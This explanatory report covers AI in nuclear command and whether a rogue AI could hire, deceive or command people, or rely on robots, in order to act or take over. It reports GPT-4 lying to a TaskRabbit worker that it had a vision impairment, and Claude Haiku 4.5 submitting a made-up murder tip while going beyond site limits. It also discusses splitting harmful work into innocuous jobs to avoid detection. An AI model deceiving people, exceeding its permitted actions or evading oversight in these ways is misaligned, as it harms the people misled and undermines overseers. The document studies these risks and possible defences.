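Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and weigh a response, according to AI Frontiers. It argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which it says depend on AI for steering, cut this to less than ten. Orlando mentions a window of three minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons can manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them, though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

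A glide weapon still takes off on a rocket, so infrared satellites should detect the launch. The defender mainly loses radar confirmation and a clear idea of the target. Losing radar confirmation is serious because the absence of radar tracks was one of Petrov's two reasons for doubting the warning.

The deadline also depends on policy. A leader has to decide within minutes only if he wants to fire his own missiles before the enemy's arrive. A country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later could wait and see whether anything explodes. This is one reason Lin insists that nobody can judge the risks of AI separately from a country's forces and plans. But if AI helped an enemy find the submarines, the country might feel it had to use its weapons early or lose them.

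Faster analysis could in theory give leaders more time. If software does in ten seconds what used to take officers five minutes, the president could have almost five more minutes to think, depending on what the military does with the time it saves. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one speaker argued that slowness is useful in itself, because diplomacy and other human contacts hold governments back. According to AI Frontiers, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous ideas in the first days of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, treats the adoption of AI as a race.

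### What Perimeter automated

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

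Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person, so Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous. They say it may still be active in some form.

The Soviet Perimeter system was safer in one respect than the warning system that misled Petrov, because it waited for an actual explosion. A leader who trusted it might also have felt less pressure to fire on an early warning, since retaliation no longer depended on his survival. But a broken communications link is weak evidence that a country's leaders are dead, and the official in the bunker might have had no good way to check. He could refuse to launch, as Petrov refused to believe his screen, but he would probably have less information than Petrov did and nobody to ask.

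The idea also has American supporters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who use much the same reasoning as the Soviets to argue that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack on Washington.

### Would a government let a machine decide?

An AI Frontiers article argued in June 2026 that no government will ever delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI. Part of its case is technical, since an AI would have to resist every enemy attempt to fool it, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Its main argument is that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would not give up the most important decision of their lives. A democratic leader who proposed doing so would probably lose office, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

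Militaries also have little to gain, according to the same article. AI is useful for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, while nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago.

This argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive, in charge and free to choose. It applies less to Perimeter, which was meant for the time after the leader's death, when he would have no power left to guard. It also doesn't cover a leader who might want to give up control because doing so would frighten his enemies.

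Schwartz and Horowitz studied this last possibility. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. If a computer will carry it out automatically, the other side can no longer hope that the leader will lose his nerve. The usual comparison is with two drivers racing towards each other, one of whom visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window.

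In their experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects such an attack. The researchers ran the experiment three times:

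- Among 800 members of the public in 2023, those who read about the automated threat thought nuclear use 12.3 percentage points more likely. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat was 20%, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat.
- Among about 1,060 members of the public in 2024, with milder wording, the automated threat was again more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was not statistically significant.
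- Among 117 members of Parliament in 2024, who each read both versions, support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when it was automated. They rated the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions.

The results are mixed, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge. The members of Parliament were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they did not find it more believable. Perhaps they were less sure of their estimate, or thought the public would more easily forgive them for giving in to a machine. Even so, a government that wanted to use nuclear threats could read these results as a reason to automate.

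The experiments are weaker evidence that a government will make such a threat. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real government would have trouble proving this to an enemy, and might be bluffing. The experiments measured how the target of a threat reacts, not whether a leader would accept the risk of making it. In the first experiment, the public thought an accidental nuclear launch was more than 13 points more likely under automation, and a leader would face that danger too.

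AI Frontiers is probably right that most leaders would refuse most of the time, but its claim that "no government" would agree is harder to defend. Nine states have nuclear weapons, one of them has already built a partly automated system, and a ruler who fears a surprise attack may care more about guaranteeing retaliation than about keeping personal control.

### What governments have promised

The United States made its commitment in law in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which Congress passed in December 2024. The section's main sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the way weapons work, through the checking of messages from commanders, or by weakening the principle that carrying out the president's decision about nuclear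 use requires "positive human actions".

Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is less strict than AI Frontiers suggests by counting it among the laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the official title as a "sense of Congress", the usual label for a statement of opinion rather than an enforceable rule. The section does declare a national policy, and an official who ignored it would have to explain why. But a later Congress could change it, and it does not bind other countries.

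In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this modest progress and a valuable first step. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the American provision to the two leaders' position. According to AI Frontiers, the leaders found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered the alternative. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Britain and France have made similar promises but Russia has not. That gap is important because Russia inherited Perimeter.

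Nobody can easily check whether a government keeps such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may be unable to tell a computer that advises an officer from one that replaces him. Lin expects verification to remain extremely difficult even with very intrusive inspections, and thinks governments are more likely to reduce the danger by limiting their own use of AI.

The promises also differ in how much of the decision they cover. Section 1638 requires human action when the military carries out the president's decision. The 2022 American nuclear policy review, which Lin quotes, promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and executing the decision. France has endorsed similar wording. Britain promises human political control, which is broader but less exact. A machine could give the president a false warning without violating the narrowest of these promises,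 as long as humans still carried out the decision.

During 2026, attention turned to what the promises require in practice. In November, the journal of the Arms Control Association, an American group, published *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature whose subtitle refers to making human control "operational". Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has meanwhile announced plans for AI technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

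### What a human can control

Requiring a person to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons protects against a machine launching them on its own, whether because of a fault, a hostile intruder or an aim that its makers did not intend. It also gives that person a chance to refuse. But it does little to help a person whose only information about what is happening comes from the machine.

Petrov's refusal depended on having radar data separate from the satellite data, some minutes to think, and enough independence to disagree with his equipment. AI could weaken any of these. If one model combines the satellite and radar data and shows an officer a single probability, the officer can no longer compare the two sources, even though the military still operates both kinds of sensor. To keep this comparison possible, the military would have to show officers the separate readings and train them to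 use these even when the AI's answer seems clear.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative raised a similar objection in September 2026, asking what meaningful human control amounts to if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. It also points out that most developers of advanced models do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

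As a remedy, it proposes that every nuclear state regularly hold an independent fail-safe review. The review would have to cover intelligence and conventional targeting systems as well as nuclear forces, because AI in those systems can influence a nuclear decision.

The specialists who met in February 2026 discussed a related option, a programme to test how people and AI perform together as well as how the software performs alone. In one exercise, reviewers could give officers a confidently worded but false AI assessment and count how many notice the error. They could then repeat the exercise, giving officers half the time. A government could run these tests without another country's agreement, but its rivals would have to trust its account of the results.

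## Could an AI get people to do the physical work?

AI systems can already get people to do small physical jobs, such as delivering a drink, but none of the cases described here shows an AI organising people to do something large, skilled and harmful. An AI that needed physical work done could pay people, deceive them, persuade them, or give them orders through an organisation they already work for. These methods often overlap. For example, an employer can both pay a worker and lie to them. People have unknowingly helped human attackers by carrying infected USB drives into isolated sites. A nuclear commander who trusted an AI's bad advice would be helping in a similar way.

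### Hired helpers

OpenAI's technical report describes a test done before GPT-4's release in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model ask a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether they were dealing with a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. This satisfied the worker, who solved the puzzle. Researchers carried out the model's steps for it and gave it hints, so GPT-4 did not manage the hiring alone, and the job involved no physical work.

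By 2026, an AI agent could hire people without a researcher's help. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search profiles, post a job, choose an applicant and pay. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an agent's listing from the site's first weeks for someone to meet "my human David" at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that offered €9 to walk in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did the job, although the listing gave no reason for it.

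It is hard to tell how often the employer is really an AI. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, 99 of which had arrived through software connections instead of the ordinary website. A person can use such a connection too, but one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. Pérez Colomé reports that in October the researcher Iman YeckehZaare found that only 72 of 779 listings were labelled as posted by an AI. The label is weak evidence, because in February the platform had marked 300 of the 303 listings as human, including all 99 that came through software. But RentAHuman's own founder says that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

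Getting the work done is harder than posting the job. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but many of these people may never have earned anything. In the February sample, 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no worker hired. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). iProfesional interviewed four people who had offered their services, and none had received a job from an AI (*La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*). One had accepted tasks that nobody paid for and had three dollars in his account.

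An AI may have more success using a company that already employs reliable workers. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which summarises a CNBC story, describes AI assistants from Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo that pass a task to a person when the software cannot handle it. One of Duckbill's services lets other developers connect their software to its workers. An AI using such a service does not have to find or judge strangers, but the company can see what it orders and refuse.

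### Deceived helpers

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

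Anthropic had told Claude to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip would have misled any detectives who believed it, whatever Claude's intent. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change this view.

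The tip went to the website's spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Officials have not explained why it went there. The blank name and contact fields may have been the reason, or it may have been luck. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) fairly describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The delay is more worrying, because if a false report had sent officers somewhere, they would have gone long before anyone at the company noticed.

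The Philadelphia case is weak evidence of how well an AI could deceive people on purpose. A model trying to get detectives to act would presumably have given them more detail and a way to reply. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents tried to deceive real people, and a human maintainer refused what they asked for.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* discusses the crowd that gathered for the nonexistent Halloween parade alongside an evening of interactive storytelling that language models planned and invited people to. The storytelling event was real, so its guests were not deceived. People went to both events to enjoy themselves and risked very little, so neither shows that an AI could get a crowd to do something risky or illegal.

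### Persuaded helpers

Krook describes a case in which a chatbot encouraged an attempted assassination. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion he had created in the app Replika that he believed his purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in royal grounds. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime.

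Chail was mentally ill and had raised the plan himself, so the chatbot encouraged him but did not recruit him. It also had no plan of its own. An AI that looked for people like Chail could talk to thousands of them at once, and more skillfully than a companion app did in 2021. But people open to such persuasion may be poorly suited to a job that requires patience and exact instructions. They may also tell their families or, like Chail, get caught before they reach the target.

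Yudkowsky and Soares also mention blackmail. A commenter on Timothy Lee's essay in Understanding AI imagined an AI that breaks into someone's email and threatens to publish it unless the person obeys. Blackmail could work on someone who would not be swayed by money or argument. But it also gives the victim a strong reason to look for a way out, such as telling the police.

### Commanded helpers

Employees follow many instructions without asking what they are for. Another reader of Lee's essay gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs. If a rogue AI controlled that software, it could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing. The reader also imagined fake phone calls that persuade people to assemble and release swarms of drones. Lee thought the examples were good but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and consumer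 drones could lead to a takeover of the world.

Lee is right about the scale, although much smaller harms would still matter. The first half of the scenario is also much more plausible than the second, because the warehouse workers would only be doing their usual job, while the people with the drones would be doing something strange at a caller's request. Workers follow only a limited range of orders. A warehouse worker will pack almost any box, but would probably phone a supervisor if instructed on screen to disable the fire alarm.

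There is little evidence yet of how well AI manages people. On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman mentions an experiment with an "AI-managed laundromat", meant to show how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. It gives no results. An AI manager of this kind also gets its authority from an owner, who can take it away.

### What would the helpers notice?

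Lee's point that workers would report a secret robot factory is a good objection to scenarios that depend on one large project. An AI could try to avoid this problem by dividing the work into small jobs that each look harmless. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a worker on RentAHuman sees a task's description but not its purpose.

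*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that hiring platforms would need filters that can judge harmless-looking steps in combination. This is difficult because the steps may be on different platforms, under different names and weeks apart. No platform would then see enough of the plan to recognise it.

But dividing up the work makes it harder to do well. A worker who has only a drawing and doesn't know what the part is for can't tell that it is the wrong size. The AI would have to write instructions that a stranger could follow without context, then check the result from a photograph that the stranger might have faked. Somebody also has to put the pieces together and take them to where they will do harm, and that person will usually have a fairly good idea of what is going on.

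Some people will accept a job that looks suspicious. One listing in the February sample was for someone to pose as another person in job interviews and daily work calls, with "discretion and confidentiality". A related advert from the same source drew 72 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuses such as creating fake accounts. However, people who apply for such a job might not go through with it, and those willing to commit fraud from home might not be willing to hurt somebody.

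An AI could approach many people and would need only a few to agree, but anyone it approached might report it. If each person had a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 63% after 100 approaches and 95% after 300. The 1% is illustrative, and the real figure would depend on how alarming the request was. An innocuous request, such as one for a cold Pepsi, could go to millions of people without a complaint. The authorities may also ignore a report, especially one about a single odd but harmless errand.

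### Who would follow the traces?

Hiring people online leaves a record of listings, messages and payments. Mehta and Deshkumar could download RentAHuman's listings without logging in. They wrote seven simple screening rules, for example to catch adverts that moved the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of the 52 was harmless. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers had read this set before writing them and a careful poster could reword an advert to avoid them. But the platform had no such screening at the time, so even a crude version would have been an improvement.

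Payments should also be traceable to a person. Krook points out that a user normally has to give an agent a bank card or a login before it can hire anyone. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir* reports that RentAHuman's terms make this user responsible for what the agent does. An AI acting without a user's knowledge would have to misuse that user's money, steal some or earn its own, and the user might notice a payment they had not made. However, RentAHuman also accepts cryptocurrency, which can make the payer harder to identify.

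Traces help only if someone examines them in time, as the ten-week delay in the Philadelphia case shows. Even a successful investigation might leave nobody to punish. Krook describes a "responsibility gap" in criminal law, in which the worker did not know about the crime, the user did not ask for it, and the AI cannot legally have a guilty mind. He proposes making users and workers liable for risks that are common knowledge. This might make workers ask more questions before accepting a strange job.

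### Can an AI make a beginner skilled?

Many dangerous jobs, unlike errands, require training. The best evidence on whether AI can help untrained people do skilled work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial of 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They could attempt a task as often as they liked, and the judges did not know which group the results came from.

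The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Although participants had weeks to practise, only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial could easily have missed a benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. In one task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, 69% of the AI group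 and 55% of the internet group succeeded, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. So some practical skills are less of a barrier than people think.

These results may not hold for later models. The models in the trial often recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. The participants were also inexperienced with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. A newer model might prompt users for one at every step and catch mistakes early. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

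In other respects the trial was easier than a secret project would be. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and they tested the skills separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. The participants could also work openly. Better advice from an AI would do little to replace these advantages, because a helper would still need somewhere to practise and a believable reason to be there.

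An AI would probably choose to hire people who already had the necessary skill, but they are scarcer, charge more, and are the most likely to recognise what a job is for. An AI that needs helpers who don't know the purpose of the work would therefore have to use less skilled people, unless it found an expert who shared its aim or did not care.

### The crime boss in prison

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that acts through other people to the crime bosses who "ran their empires from behind bars". The comparison shows that someone can direct physical crimes without being there. But these bosses had built their organisations before they went to prison, and the organisations survived outside. The bosses already had deputies who had worked with them for years, a source of income, and a reputation for punishing people who disobeyed.

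An AI that contacts strangers through a website has none of this. The strangers owe it nothing, and if one of them takes the money without doing the job, the AI has no one to send to confront them. It could try to build loyalty as an ordinary employer might, by paying promptly for honest work and slowly offering larger jobs. That would take time and money, and each honest job would add to a record that an investigator could later follow.

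An AI might get physical work done faster by using an organisation that already exists. It could imitate the boss's voice on the phone, which would work until a deputy checked. It could also offer its services to a gang or an armed group that wants its capabilities. The group would have its own aims and might well be using the AI, in which case the danger is misuse as much as loss of control. A company that puts an AI in charge of its staff also gives it an organisation, but the owners can remove the AI more easily than the police can break a boss's hold on his gang.

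A gang boss in prison can hold only a few conversations, often with guards listening, while an AI could hold thousands at once and remember them all. But the AI's developer may be able to read all of those conversations and can shut the AI down. A gang can choose another leader and carry on, but people the AI had hired for single errands would have no reason to continue once the instructions and payments stopped.

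## Could an AI rely on robots and run without people?

An AI with enough robots could avoid the difficulties of hiring people, who might ask what a job is for or report it to the police. But today's robots are much better at tasks they have practised than at new ones, and they could not keep a data centre supplied with power and parts. If every human worker disappeared tomorrow, most AI systems would probably stop within days, because the electricity would fail long before the chips wore out. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will still depend on people in ten years or in fifty.

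### Sorting car parts, and everything else

Google DeepMind's newest robot-control model, announced on 10 November, turns camera images and instructions into movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) describes the factory trial, in which a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, worked on live production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. The models had a few weeks of extra training first and performed almost as well in the factory as in the laboratory.

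A factory can tolerate a 4% failure rate if somebody nearby fixes the mistakes, but the risk of failure adds up over a longer job. If a repair had 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success and no second tries, the robot would finish it 44% of the time. Real robots would do better because they can often try again, though not when a mistake breaks the part. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* quotes a DeepMind director, Kanishka Rao, as saying that the last 4% will be difficult to close. Carolina Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, said developers have to choose between making a robot as accurate as possible at particular tasks and making it able to do many.

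Robots succeed less often when the task is new. The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its model on 312 tasks with real robots, without demonstrations or extra training for any of them. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) reports that the model completed 55.1% of the tasks.

### Can a language model drive a robot?

Accounts of AI takeover mostly concern general models, the successors of GPT and Claude, and these can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine general models on a simulated humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting. Each model therefore made 100 scored attempts.

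In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of them. It played a toy piano and handled a conveyor without a mistake, and all nine models steered the robot around a warehouse perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models racked five dishes in total. Grasping was the main problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

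*Robots' Last Exam*, a benchmark published three days later, tested whole jobs, such as making a drink in a café. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* compares results from the benchmark's two modes. When the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs. When they controlled a simulated robot with a real robot's arms and joints, none of the nine models finished any. Planning was therefore part of the difficulty, since even Fable failed most jobs without the limits of a body, but those limits made the jobs harder. Fable did much better on short, separate tasks that began from a prepared state, completing 46 of 80.

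How a model connects to a robot greatly affects what it can do. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software. The same model succeeded in all ten with an improved version, which also cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four. Better tools also raised success on simulated substations, so a poor score with one set of controls is weak evidence of what a model could do with another.

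Speed and model size are further limits. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds between movements and was far too large to run on board a robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers. If an AI relied on robots for its own upkeep, a robot sent to mend a broken network link might lose contact with the model controlling it. The robot would need a smaller model on board for such jobs.

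### Why repairs are harder

The brackets at Mercedes-Benz come in known shapes and go into known trays. A worker who repairs a cooling pump may have to find out which pump has failed, reach it behind other pipes, and loosen a rusted bolt. The replacement may then not quite fit. Each of these problems can be new, and a mistake can turn a small fault into a large one.

Robot companies regularly run into much milder surprises than these. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface but not on one very rough carpet. Some older robots from another company shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly flexed out of position.

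Putting things back together also seems harder than taking them apart. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* summarises charts showing that DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. DeepMind reports that the new model's success rate is 30 to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task. Even if the rate for screwing in a bulb doubled to 72%, the robot would still fail in more than a quarter of attempts.

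Lists of things robots cannot do go out of date quickly. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots soon did both using only cameras. A person guided the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the recordings were used to train a model. A company could do the same for common repairs, such as replacing a server's power supply. Power stations and chip factories also have many faults that each occur only once in ten years, and training robots to repair those would be much harder.

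### Millions of arms, few of them independent

The consultancy Deloitte expected the number of installed industrial robots to pass 5 million in 2025 and perhaps reach 5.5 million in 2026. Amazon alone deployed its millionth robot in 2025, according to The Robot Report (2026). An AI could use far fewer robots than this, because the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a remote human operator, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Even with different software, an arm bolted to the floor of a car factory couldn't repair a power line.

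Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. Cotra and Lee spoke of thousands or tens of thousands of them in their debate about self-sufficient AI. But production is growing fast. Exame mentions Chinese factories that assemble one every ten minutes. At that pace, a factory would make about 52,000 a year running around the clock, or about 12,000 with a single weekday shift.

An AI could also try to take over robots that belong to somebody else. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, says AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet. Google DeepMind has published a set of disguised requests for dangerous actions, and its supervising model resisted about 99% of them. That resistance protects against someone who tries to trick the robot with words, but it offers less protection against an intruder who takes direct control, as a model did with the robotic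 arm in Booz Allen's test.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories matter because several accounts of AI takeover assume that an AI could invent something physical and have it made. Fixed machines in these laboratories can measure out liquids, move samples and record results, so humanoid robots are rarely needed. An AI can use the results to choose the next experiment. Some companies sell such experiments over the internet. Automation makes an AI less dependent on people for routine, repeated work and lets it run many trials at once.

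People still restock materials, clear blockages and do the steps that no machine exists for. General-purpose robots are beginning to do some of this work. DeepMind's laboratory tests included moving liquid with a pipette, but GPT-6 Astra struggled with precise tasks in a benchmark that includes putting tubes into a rack. An outside laboratory can also turn down an order, and an AI would need to buy equipment and find space to set up its own. Timothy Lee's objection that experiments take time still applies, although automation reduces the number of people who might notice the experiments.

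### From a running model back to the mine

An AI model runs on chips in servers, which need cooling, a network and constant electricity. The electricity comes from power stations over lines and transformers that wear out. Making a replacement chip takes a factory full of extremely complicated machines, each with its own suppliers. The factory etches chips into silicon wafers, which Cotra, in a January 2026 essay, traces back to very pure quartz from a few specialised mines.

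People work at every stage, often in places where a robot would have trouble moving. In the debate, Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl through narrow spaces to connect them. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Nobody has counted the people whose work today's AI systems need, but Cotra guesses there are tens of millions, and Lee agrees.

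The answer depends on how much of this chain an AI would have to replace. Cotra defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. That would eventually require new mines, factories and science, which is more than they would need just to stay switched on. An AI could delay needing a chip factory by shrinking its models so that more copies fit on the chips it already has, but it would still need a power supply.

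### How long would the lights stay on?

No one has tested what happens when a large power grid is left unattended, so any estimate has to rely on what is known about ordinary faults and stored supplies.

The chips would last longest. In its 2024 report on training Llama 3 with about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. Faults in the processors or their memory caused 220 of these. Even if each of the 220 had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, and at that rate half would still work after seven years. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions without much human help. The cooling would probably fail sooner than the chips, as pumps broke down and filters clogged.

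Electricity is the weak point for an AI trying to run without people. Data centres usually keep enough diesel to run their backup generators for between half a day and a few days. On the grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. Coal plants need people to keep the fuel moving, gas plants depend on pipelines and compressors, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when the grid becomes unstable. In August 2003, a few power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while an alarm system was out of order, and about 50 million people lost power. Without anybody to respond to such faults, most large grids would probably fail within hours or days, though an area with plenty of hydroelectric power might last for weeks.

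An AI that already ran the control rooms could do better. It could balance the grid, cut off every customer except its own data centres and start reserve plants remotely, but it could not replace a burnt-out transformer, which takes a crew on site. An AI that had prepared might do better still, since a single data centre with its own solar panels, batteries and stock of spare parts could perhaps run for years if robots could fit the parts. This would keep some copies of the AI running, but it would fall far short of Cotra's growing population.

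### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to take over AI research within a few years, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Automating the supply chain would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades. The peanut-butter result is some evidence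 against his point about touch, but it doesn't show how long a robot would last.

They also disagree about how quickly working machines spread. Six years ago, Lee wrote about a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself.

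The research organisation Forethought supports the faster view in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It expects AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, doubling about once a year with existing physical technology. The estimate assumes that AI has already automated all the thinking involved, which is a large part of what Lee doubts.

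As a rough calculation, suppose factories make 50,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. If the robots never wore out, the number in use would pass 10 million in the eighth year. If each lasted one year, it would pass 10 million in the ninth, and if each lasted only a week, in the fifteenth. So even very fragile robots would not delay the outcome by 40 years if production kept doubling. Lee argues more convincingly that production would not keep doubling, because hardly anyone would buy a robot that breaks every week. He expects companies to use cheaper specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a job and to pay a person for the rest.

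Cotra's newsletter uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely produce something in an industry with no people at all. No major industry has reached it, even though machines do most of the work on many farms. Automating the last 1% of the work matters a great deal for self-sufficiency but adds very little to profits, so companies have little reason to pay for it. However, Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become cheap enough to make that last step almost free.

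She also mentions a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligence designs tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines that replace the whole supply chain. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades of new research. This is the same dispute about thinking and experiment as before, and records of how fast factories grow do not help to settle it.

### Would dependence on people protect them?

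If an AI killed everyone while it still needed people to run power stations, it would soon lose power and shut down. An AI that wanted to keep existing, or to achieve anything that takes longer than a few days, would have a strong reason not to do this. Cotra accepts this argument where extinction is concerned, and the think tank RAND likewise treats an AI's ability to survive without human maintainers as a requirement for causing extinction.

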